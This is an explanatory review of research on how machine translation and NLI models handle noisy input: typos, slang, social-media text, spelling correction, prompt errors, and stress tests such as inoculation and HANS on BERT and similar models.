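Copied sentences did by far the most damage. Adding copies equal to only 5% of the clean data lowered the neural system's score to 17.6, about as low as the whole web collection did. In the hand count, 4% of the web pairs were identical on both sides and another 10% had German on both sides, so untranslated German may explain most of the loss. When the copies equaled 20% of the clean data, the neural system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged.

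Bérard and colleagues at Naver met the same problem in the 2019 competition. Their first French–English system, trained on unfiltered data, left 126 of MTNT's test sentences in French and produced 46 translations unrelated to the source. It translated "T'as trouvé un champion on dirait!" ("You got yourself a champion it seems!") as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" The team traced such phrases to faulty sentence pairs in one web collection. Removing pairs in the wrong language or of very different lengths raised the score from 34.4 to 39.6 but left ten of the unrelated translations. The team chose a stricter filter, which removed those ten but lowered the score to 38.7.

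## Are current translation systems still sensitive to noise?

Typos harm current translation systems much less than they harmed those of 2017, when one keyboard error in every word reduced a system's BLEU score almost to zero. In the most detailed comparison, GPT-3.5 lost an estimated 4 COMET points when every English word had two letters swapped, while a small system trained on a single language pair lost about 71. GPT-3.5 still had considerable trouble with misspelt Korean. Slang and missing context also remain difficult. Even leading models of 2026 failed on about a fifth of the Chinese social media comments in a set chosen to be hard to translate.

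### One number for the whole decline

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Ben Peters and André Martins put typos into 10% to 100% of the words in a set of test sentences, translated each version, and scored the output with COMET. They always gave COMET the clean source sentence.

To summarise how fast a system's score falls, they fitted a straight line to the losses. Let *x* be the noise rate, from 0 to 1, and *d*(*x*) the COMET score at that rate minus the score on clean text. The line is

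*d*(*x*) ≈ β*x*

It passes through the origin because clean text has no loss by definition. If the researchers measure the score at rates *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, least squares gives

β = Σ *x*ᵢ *d*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *x*ᵢ²

Peters and Martins call β the COMET-slope, the change in COMET that the line predicts when every word contains a typo. A slope near zero means the system is robust. The table gives slopes for English-to-French translation when letters in the English sentences are swapped. OPUS is the small system trained on one language pair.

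| | Clean score | COMET-slope | Predicted loss, 2% of words | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.02 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.46 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) use the rule of thumb that only differences of more than 0.5 COMET points are meaningful. At about that size, COMET scores match human judgements of which of two systems is better 75 to 80% of the time. By this rule, typos in a tenth of the words make no meaningful difference to GPT-3.5's score but a large difference to OPUS's.

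A straight line can misestimate the loss at low noise rates, which matter most in practice. The formula gives most of its weight to heavy noise. If the rates are 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, the three highest carry 64% of the weight and the three lowest less than 4%. Suppose a system loses 50*x*² points, so that a few typos do little harm but heavy noise does a lot. Its slope is about −39, which predicts a loss of 3.9 points at a noise rate of 10%, although the actual loss is only 0.5. If the loss is 50√*x* instead, the line predicts 5.9 points at 10%, but the actual loss is 15.8. The slope is adequate for ranking systems as far apart as OPUS and GPT-3.5, but it gives a poor estimate of the points lost to one typo in fifty words.

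### Four systems and four kinds of typo

The test sentences come from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with translations in about 200 languages. Peters and Martins translated between English and four other languages (German, French, Korean and Portuguese) in both directions, using four systems:

- **OPUS** is a family of small networks with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair.
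- **NLLB** has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages.
- **Tower** is a language model with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and fine-tuned for translation in ten languages.
- **GPT-3.5** is OpenAI's commercial model, whose size and training data are not public.

Each typo swapped two adjacent letters, dropped a letter, doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard that speakers of the language normally use.

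| English to French | Clean score | Swapped | Missing | Doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

All four systems score within about a point of each other on clean text, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. As typos increased, OPUS lost quality fastest in all 32 combinations of typo type and translation direction, and GPT-3.5 lost quality slowest in all but one.

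Doubled letters did the least damage, perhaps because they remove nothing from the word and because people often repeat letters on purpose, as in "sooo". GPT-3.5 coped better with swapped letters than with missing or wrong ones. Human readers also find wrong letters harder than jumbled ones. OPUS lost about as much from swaps as from wrong letters, which suggests that having all the right letters helped it little when they were in the wrong order. GPT-4 may be better still at unscrambling. Peters and Martins cite *Unnatural Error Correction* by Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) as evidence that it can repair some scrambled text.

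The researchers also measured fluency by using the language model GPT-2 to estimate how predictable the text of each translation was. When they swapped letters in French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English even at high noise rates. A reader who doesn't know French would therefore get little warning that a translation had become less accurate.

### What makes the newer systems robust?

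The open models were not trained or designed specifically to withstand typos. One obvious possible explanation for their robustness is size, since even the smallest of the three larger systems whose size is known has 14 times as many parameters as OPUS. Another is that they were trained on many languages. To test both explanations, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swap experiment with three more multilingual models.

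NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters declined about as slowly as the full NLLB. But M2M, a multilingual model of nearly the same size (1.2 billion), declined almost as much as OPUS, so neither size nor multilingual training is enough to make a system robust. Size may still help, since the decline of a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB was between the two extremes. But that version was trained partly to reproduce the output of a much larger NLLB model, so it differs from the others in more than size.

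Tokenisation explains part of the difference. A typo usually breaks a word into more subword pieces. The researchers counted how many pieces each system uses per English word.

| | Clean text | Neighbouring-key errors | Increase | COMET-slope for these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 117% | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 57% | −25.1 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 74% | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 80% | −8.2 |

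OPUS's tokeniser breaks up misspelt words the most, and OPUS's score falls the most. But the number of pieces grows faster for GPT-3.5 than for NLLB, and GPT-3.5's score falls only a third as much as NLLB's. GPT-3.5 must be better at working out the meaning of unusual pieces.

Korean is a second counterexample to the idea that overlap between the clean and noisy pieces determines robustness. Tower and GPT-3.5 split even clean Korean into many small pieces (6.4 and 4.2 per word), so a typo changes a smaller part of the sequence. When every Korean word had swapped letters, Tower's pieces still overlapped with the clean ones by 50%, compared with 28% for NLLB, but Tower's slope was slightly steeper (−26.2 compared with −22.9).

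The extra pieces also make translation slower. Even deleting a letter lengthens the sequence the system has to process.

### Scoring real posts without reference translations

Artificial typos are easy to control but may not resemble what people write. To test systems on real errors, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people rewrote in standard spelling. The dataset has no translations, so they compared each system's output for the two versions.

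Let *x* be the clean post, *y* its translation, and *y*′ the translation of the noisy post. They used three measures:

- **faux-BLEU** is BLEU(*y*′, *y*), which treats the translation of the clean post as if it were the reference.
- **faux-COMET** makes the same comparison with COMET.
- **ΔQE** is QE(*x*, *y*) − QE(*x*, *y*′), where QE is a quality estimate from COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference. Both terms use the clean post as the source.

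High values are good for the first two measures, while ΔQE should be close to zero. All three measure consistency, so a system that gave the same wrong translation for both versions would get a perfect result on each. The measures are therefore meaningful only for systems that translate clean text well. faux-BLEU also penalises a system for translating the noisy post equally well in different words.

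| | faux-BLEU, English to German | faux-COMET, English to German | ΔQE, English to German | ΔQE, German to English | ΔQE, English to Spanish | ΔQE, Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 82.1 | 81.8 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| NLLB | 86.1 | 86.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Tower | 87.3 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The ranking by ΔQE is the same as before, but the gap is narrower. OPUS lost three to six times as much as GPT-3.5 here, whereas its slope for swapped letters from English to German was 19 times as steep as GPT-3.5's. About 7% of the English words are non-standard. At that rate, GPT-3.5's English-to-German slopes predict losses of at most 0.6 points, but ΔQE was twice that. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different programs, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 handles the spellings in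 real posts less well than random slips, or that the straight line underestimates the damage at low noise rates.

When translating MTNT's Reddit comments from English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET points and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3. This 3.8-point gap is 2.7 points wider than the gap on the clean FLORES sentences. Since 2.18% of the words are misspelt, the slopes predict that spelling accounts for about 1.5 points of the increase, or roughly half. The rest probably comes from slang and informal style. Fine-tuning on MTNT's training pairs raised OPUS to 79.4 and NLLB from 79.2 to 80.9, which is slightly above Tower's 80.7.

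### When does it help to correct the text first?

Correcting the source before translation helps weak systems with badly misspelt text, but it can make strong systems worse. Peters and Martins tried correcting with JamSpell, a fast spell checker that considers only a few neighbouring words, and with mT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter network that rewrites the whole sentence.

When at least half of the English words contained typos, correcting them with mT5 before translation raised OPUS's score for French by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. The corrector also makes mistakes, and the translation system can't recover the original from a wrongly corrected sentence. GPT-3.5 interprets typos so well that these mistakes hurt its translations more than the typos do.

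Running a corrector on clean text did little harm. mT5 never lowered a system's COMET score by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered one by more than half a point. On MTNT, however, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least one point.

| COMET on MTNT, English to French | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Fine-tuned on MTNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
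| NLLB | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 | – |

Reddit comments contain few misspellings and many unusual words that a corrector may wrongly change, and neither corrector was trained on such text. Some comments did improve, though the averages don't show it. With Tower as the translation system, mT5 improved 29% of the comments and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%.

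Choosing the best of the three translations for each comment would raise OPUS's score to 78.7, which is still below the score from fine-tuning. The researchers also used the reference translations to choose, and a real service doesn't have those.

### A comparison with human translators

None of these scores measures how well people would translate the same text. Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Koponen (2024) compare human and machine translation in *Effects of different types of noise in user-generated reviews*. They marked 824 noisy spots in 196 English Amazon reviews, including misspellings, stray capitals and missing pronouns. For each spot, an annotator judged whether the Croatian, Russian and Finnish translations kept the irregularity, corrected it, or contained an error because of it.

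| Noisy spots that caused a translation error (%) | All kinds | Misspellings | Informal expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation systems | 12.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Translation students | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Professional translators | 1.9 | 1.6 | 6.9 |

The first row averages the two best Croatian systems from a 2022 competition with Google Translate, DeepL and an OPUS model. GPT-3.5 made about a third as many errors as these systems, but it still made errors on misspellings more often than people did. The samples are small. With 84 misspellings and three languages, GPT-3.5's 7.5% amounts to about 19 errors and the professionals' 1.6% to about four.

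Informal expressions caused more errors than misspellings for every group, including the professionals. The overall figures look low partly because more than half of the noisy spots involve capitals, punctuation and spacing, which rarely affect the meaning.

### Newer models and other languages

GPT-3.5, Tower and NLLB are now old. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in 12 languages. Their program, MULTYPO, imitates typing on each language's keyboard. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, inserts or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a typist hits with different hands. It picks a word *w* with a probability proportional to the square root of its length,

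√|*w*| / Σ √|*w*|

because people make more typos in long words. It never changes numbers, so the correct answer to a mathematical question stays the same.

One experiment compared MULTYPO with random letter changes and with real edits from Wikipedia's history. It used FLORES sentences in English, German, French and Hindi, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Translation score, Gemma 3 4B | 10% of words altered | 40% | 70% |
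|---|---|---|---|
| MULTYPO | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Random letter changes | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |

At a 10% error rate, the kind of error made no difference. At higher rates, simulated keyboard slips did the least harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training text probably contains similar ones. The translation scores only partly support this, since real Wikipedia edits did the most harm. But some of those edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, and a system loses points for translating the new word correctly.

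The language of the misspelt text matters too. The Gemma models were more robust to typos in English source text than to typos in other languages translated into English. Tower showed the same pattern in Peters and Martins's experiments, with slopes of −17 to −19 for swapped letters in English and −26 to −29 for the other four languages. NLLB, a dedicated translation system, had no consistent advantage with English. A likely reason for the difference is that large language models are trained mostly on English text, and therefore also on more misspelt English.

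Korean was GPT-3.5's clearest weakness.

| COMET-slope, Korean to English | Swapped | Missing | Doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | −50.0 | −44.1 | −31.1 | −38.5 |
| NLLB | −22.9 | −20.8 | −4.2 | −26.4 |
| Tower | −26.2 | −24.6 | −7.7 | −23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −20.9 | −17.8 | −5.6 | −16.3 |

With swapped letters, GPT-3.5's slope was −20.9 for translation from Korean but only −4.8 from English into Korean. The model had trouble with misspelt Korean input, not with producing Korean. Korean script combines several letters into one syllable block. Peters and Martins applied the typos to individual letters, as a typist would make them, so one wrong letter changes the whole block.

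For languages in other scripts, Zhao and colleagues report each language's loss only as a combined figure for translation and four other kinds of test. The table shows how much of their score two model families lost when 10% of the words had typos.

| Relative loss (%) | English | German | French | Greek | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
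| Qwen3 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

(A negative loss is a gain.)

They conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a familiar script, such as the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Bengali fit this conclusion well, but Greek doesn't, because Gemma lost nothing there despite the different alphabet. In Russian, Gemma lost 12% but Qwen only 5%. They also describe English as consistently the most robust language, but Qwen lost less in four of the other seven. Because not every test exists in every language, some of the differences may come from the mix of tests rather than the languages. Neither the noise in these experiments nor the artificial typos of Peters and Martins represent dialect, where unusual spellings are regular and often deliberate.

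### Typos outside translation

Typos also lower scores on other tasks, but how much depends on the task and how it is scored. On mathematical word problems, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's score fell from 53.8% with typos in 10% of the words to 38.8% with typos in 70%. MULTYPO does not change numbers, so altered digits can't explain this drop. Altered digits may, however, have inflated the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured on such problems.

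Zhao and colleagues describe NLI as comparatively robust, and the same model's accuracy did fall less on XNLI than in mathematics, from 55.8% to 43.2% over the same range. But guessing would score 33%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by more than half, from about 22 points to 10. Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their scores. Instruction tuning and more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but didn't make the models more robust.

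French writers often leave out accents and apostrophes, typing "ecole" for "école" or "jai" for "j'ai". In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The seven tasks included NLI, reading comprehension and mathematics, but not translation. In the noisier of two versions, their program removed apostrophes from 5% of words, removed accents from 10%, or added keyboard errors to 10%.

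Averaged over the three kinds of change, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Keyboard errors lowered it the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The small average drop is reassuring for French speakers, because wrong accents were among the most common errors in the real French misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk collected. The losses are much smaller than those Zhu and colleagues found in English at the same noise rate, but Yu and colleagues left numbers unchanged and let the models choose from a list of answers, which makes the task more forgiving.

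Automatic correction with the grammar checker LanguageTool recovered between 0.2 and 0.9 points in the noisier version. The researchers accepted only corrections of the three kinds of error they had introduced, an advantage that a corrector wouldn't have with ordinary text.

### Errors in the instruction

When people translate with a language model, they write an instruction as well as supplying the text, and either can contain errors. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) left the source text clean and put errors into the instruction. Some versions contained misspellings, such as "Tranzlate dhiss from" for "Translate this from", while others imitated the simplified phrases of learners or the casual style of people in a hurry. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Czech–Ukrainian,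 German–English and English–Chinese.

They found that spelling errors mattered most and simplified phrases least. They based this on the correlation between translation quality and the faulty instruction's similarity to the original, which was 0.75 for phonetic misspellings, 0.49 for ordinary ones and 0.18 for simplified phrases. A correlation measures how consistently quality falls as errors accumulate, but not how far it falls. The choice between four correctly spelled instructions made more difference than most realistic errors did.

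Most of the lower scores arose because the models more often added remarks such as "here is your translation", repeated the source, or answered in the wrong language, not because they translated worse. COMET penalises added text that a human reader could ignore, and it can miss a wrong language, such as Russian instead of Ukrainian. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its lower scores more often came from worse translations.

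The models often translated correctly even when the instruction was illegible, such as one that began "Reaajaky fgo trormm" and then gave the names of the two languages and the source text. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that language names followed by a sentence are a common pattern in training data, so the models could recognise the task without the verb. Their experiment provides little evidence about typos in the source text, because no such pattern can supply the missing word there.

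### Slang, context and house rules

For systems that can handle typos, most of the remaining difficulty in user-written text comes from slang and style, which are harder to score. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions for four sets of human translations of social media posts. Where the instructions lacked a rule, they inferred one from how the translators had worked.

| | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
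|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and bad grammar | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Repeated letters ("gooooaaaalllll") | remove | imitate | imitate | imitate |
| Informal acronyms ("TBH") | usually expand | usually expand | find an equivalent | find an equivalent |
| Hashtags | copy | copy | translate | translate if part of the sentence |
| Unusual punctuation | standardise | copy | copy | copy |

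The rules for all four test sets say that a translator should correct misspellings, so a reference-based score is a fair test of how a system handles typos. The rules differ on nearly everything that gives a post its tone. RoCS-MT and PFSMB share only five of the twelve rules the researchers examined. A system that translates "TBH" as the equivalent of "to be honest" could therefore lose points on one set and gain them on another.

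Nishimwe and colleagues then gave three language models the translation rules of one dataset and tested the models on that dataset or another. Scores varied considerably with the instructions and improved when the rules matched the test dataset. A low score on social media text may therefore mean only that the system and the human translators followed different rules.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CULTURE-CMT*, tested much newer models on 572 Chinese comments containing slang, references to the surrounding discussion, or both. One commenter will watch anyone except "Ziwei", who they say has no fighting spirit. The comment appeared under a post about a tennis tournament, where "Ziwei" is a fans' nickname for Alexander Zverev, but it is also the name of a character in a well-known television drama. The table shows the share of translations that an automatic judge said failed to convey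 the meaning, tone or intention. The models answered without extended reasoning.

| Ineffective translations (%) | With the post and earlier comment | Comment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20.3 | 24.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.9 | 28.7 |

Wu and colleagues selected difficult comments from an initial 40,000, partly by checking that independent translations of a comment differed in substance, so these figures don't mean that the models mistranslate a fifth of ordinary comments. The judge is also fallible. It agreed with human raters only 77% of the time about whether a translation was effective, and it can't reliably separate Qwen3.8-Max from Claude Opus 5, whose results differ by 15 comments. The benefit of context is uncertain too, because when the models received context, the judge did as well, and it may have judged better with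 it.

With extended reasoning and context, a much smaller model had the lowest failure rate. The team had fine-tuned this 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million social media examples, and it failed on 16% of the slang comments, 12% of the context-dependent ones and 27% of those with both problems. The team also trained the judge from a Qwen model on social media text, so the judge and the translation model may share preferences that human readers don't. But the result fits Michel and Neubig's earlier finding that training on real Reddit comments helps.

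## What does a failure show about a model?

A low stress-test score can have several causes. The network may be unable to learn the relation, the relation may be missing from its training data, the test's labels may be disputable, or one training run may have turned out badly. For the NLI tests of 2018 and 2019, the evidence points most often to the training data. Training on a hundred examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap on two of Naik and colleagues' tests, although a network can also close a gap by learning a pattern specific to the test. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Copies of BERT that scored alike on MultiNLI got between 0% and 66% right on one simple kind of sentence.

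Schlegel and colleagues distinguish an architecture, which is a type of network such as ESIM, from a model, which is a network of that type trained on particular data. A stress test without training examples measures only the model. To find out what the architecture can learn, researchers also have to train it on examples of the phenomenon being tested.

| Explanation of a low score | Evidence that would support it |
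|---|---|
| The architecture cannot learn the relation | The failure persists after training on many varied examples |
| The training data never showed it | Suitable examples remove the failure, even on new varieties of the phenomenon |
| The labels are disputable | People reject them, or the "wrong" answer is a defensible reading |
| The training run was unlucky | Other copies, trained in the same way, succeed |

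### A small dose of the test

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith propose a way to separate the first two explanations. Like a vaccine, it exposes the network to a little of what harms it:

1. Train a network on the original data, then score it on the original test and the stress test. The difference is the gap.
2. Continue training on a few stress-test examples that play no part in the scoring. Stop when accuracy on the original development set hasn't improved for five passes.
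3. Score the network on both tests again.
4. Repeat with larger samples, up to 1,000 examples. Each sample includes the smaller ones.

If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the problem was probably a lack of variety in the original data, not the architecture. If both scores stay the same, Liu and colleagues infer that the model has a fundamental weakness. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because they have different label proportions or different shortcuts.

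They applied this to five of Naik and colleagues' tests, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention trained on MultiNLI.

| Stress test | Gap after inoculation | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | Nearly closes; 100 examples are enough for ESIM | Holds |
| Typos, length | Hardly changes | Holds |
| Numbers | Closes; ESIM needs 100 examples, Decomposable Attention 750 | Falls substantially |

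"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" leaves out the antonym test because all its pairs are contradictions, so fine-tuning on them would only teach a network to always answer "contradiction". The same objection largely applies to fine-tuning on Breaking NLI.

The typo result is weaker evidence of an inherent limit than it seems, because a thousand examples with one typo each are very few. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that builds part of each word's vector from its letters, and it adapted no better. But Belinkov and Bisk's letter-based translation system overcame keyboard errors almost completely after training on a large dataset full of them. A thousand examples were not enough for the NLI models, but we don't know whether a hundred thousand would have been. On the length test, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its original score, so inoculation had little to repair.

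The results also depend on how the researchers chose the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the network. For each sample size, they tried several rates and reported results for the one with the best stress-test score. This makes the failures on typos and length more convincing, since even the best rate didn't help. It may also exaggerate the damage to the original scores, because a lower rate might have preserved them while only slightly reducing the stress-test score.

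### Learning the test's own pattern

Liu and colleagues don't believe that ESIM learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. They found that three rules can solve 82% of the numbers test without ever comparing two numbers.

| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Pairs | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 1,235 | Contradiction | 1,235 |
| In the premise | 2,664 | Neutral | 2,532 |
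| Only in the hypothesis | 3,697 | Entailment | 2,466 |
| All | 7,596 | | 6,233 |

(Their appendix has premise and hypothesis the other way round, which doesn't fit how Naik and colleagues built the pairs. The total is the same either way.)

Closing the gap on this test is therefore not evidence of numerical reasoning. The rules are also a better baseline than guessing. After training on *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa scored 80.6%, which is about what the rules score, although it had no examples of the test to learn the rules from.

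The same doubt applies to the word overlap and negation tests, where every example contains the same added phrase. Naik and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that a network can learn to ignore one phrase and still fail on another.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in reading comprehension. They trained a network, BiDAF, on 400 of Jia and Liang's questions, which add a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. The training closed more than 60% of the gap between the network's scores on ordinary questions and on these, but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 7%. They suspected that the network had learned to ignore the last sentence.

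Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this suspicion on ELECTRA-small by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph so that the distracting sentence could appear anywhere. They also tried training the model on the most ambiguous questions, those on which its answers had fluctuated most during training.

| F1 score | Ordinary questions | Distracting sentence last | Sentences shuffled |
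|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| After 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| After the 500 most ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 |

The network trained on random examples gained 10.3 points when the distracting sentence came last but only 4.9 when it could be anywhere, so about half of the improvement depended on the sentence's position. Choosing ambiguous examples instead helped somewhat, but the network still lost more than 40% of its gain when the position varied. These gains may also be too high, because the test set appears to have included the questions used for training.

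### From one variety to another

A stronger check is to train a model on one variety of a phenomenon and test it on another. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) did this with BERT for dative alternation (the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and for comparing numbers after "more than" and "less than".

They turned MultiNLI sentences into templates and asked crowd workers to fill the gaps, so that one template produced hundreds of sentences with the same structure. A program then generated the hypotheses. For example, it used "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" to generate "more than 2 years" as an entailment, "less than 5 years" as a contradiction and "8 years" as neutral.

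BERT trained only on MultiNLI scored 51% on datives and 40% on numbers. On datives, it got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2% of the contradictions, so it was again treating shared words as a sign of entailment. Further training on each phenomenon fixed these failures for test sentences of the same variety. BERT reached about 90% on dative contradictions within 4,000 examples and did well on numbers after 10,000. Its MultiNLI score fell by about 2 points after the dative training and by up to 6.5 after the number training. By the reasoning of inoculation, the original failures came from a blind spot in MultiNLI, since BERT was able to learn both phenomena.

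Changing the variety complicated this verdict:

- **Datives with new verbs:** BERT did about as well on verbs that were absent from the dative examples as on those it had seen.
- **Datives in more complex sentences:** Training on short, simple sentences was not enough for long ones. BERT needed complex examples too.
- **Numbers in more complex sentences:** After 3,000 examples, complexity made a difference of at most 3.2 points.
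- **New numbers:** BERT trained on numbers from 30 to 49 stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples.

Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT is inherently weak with numbers and mostly memorised pairs. Memorisation would have been easy, because the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form 400 ordered pairs, so each pair appears about 50 times on average in 20,000 examples.

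However, their other experiment casts doubt on the word "inherent". Trained on 100,000 examples with numbers from 2 to 999, BERT was nearly perfect on new templates. That range has almost a million ordered pairs. If the program drew the numbers fairly evenly, the training examples covered at most a tenth of them, so BERT must have learned something more general than a list of pairs. The failure with new ranges may therefore come from narrow training, since BERT could fit the examples from 30 to 49 without learning a rule that also holds for 250.

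### Word order and HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed HANS, a test that a model will fail if it relies on shared words. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Half of the hypotheses follow from the premise and half don't, and the items are grouped by which of three shortcuts they expose.

| Shortcut: assume that the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
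|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| any unbroken sequence of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

The set has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. The researchers tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention, BERT, and SPINN, a network that combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. All four nearly always predicted "entailment", so they got almost every item right when that was the correct answer and usually less than 10% right when it wasn't.

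Few training examples in MultiNLI contradict the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Of the training pairs that fit this pattern, 2,158 are entailments and only 261 have another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can learn a special rule for these negations and keep the shortcut for everything else.

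McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size. BERT, ESIM and SPINN did very well on HANS after this training, and BERT's score on MultiNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. These architectures can evidently represent the differences that HANS tests.

Decomposable Attention still failed on some templates, and these failures do come from its architecture, which ignores word order. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", it cannot distinguish "The managers helped the senators", which follows, from "The senators helped the managers", which doesn't. Both hypotheses contain the same words, so the network must give both the same answer, whatever data it is trained on.

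Because the new items shared HANS's templates, the other three networks might have just memorised the templates. To check this, the researchers left six of the 30 templates out of the added data and tested on those six. They did this five times, with different templates each time. BERT's results were mixed.

| BERT's accuracy on templates left out of training (%) | Correct answer | MultiNLI only | With the other templates |
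|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | No entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | No entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. / The judges saw the athlete. | Entailment | 98 | 20 |

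After the new training, BERT scored perfectly on "unless", but its accuracy on "because" fell to 3%. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, learning to reject any clause after such a word instead of generalising successfully. The added HANS examples did help on an outside set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", greatly with short sentences and modestly with long ones.

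### A hundred copies of BERT

The original HANS experiment tested one trained copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies. All started from the same pretrained BERT and trained on the same MultiNLI pairs. They differed only in the order of those pairs and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

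On MultiNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS items where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, they scored between 5% and 55%. The table compares these copies with the single copy from the first study.

| Accuracy (%) | Single copy | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
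| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The single copy scored below the mean in every row. If its training examples had been in a different order, the first study might have reported that BERT got two thirds of the swapped sentences right instead of none. The 0% is a result for that copy and is weak evidence about BERT in general.

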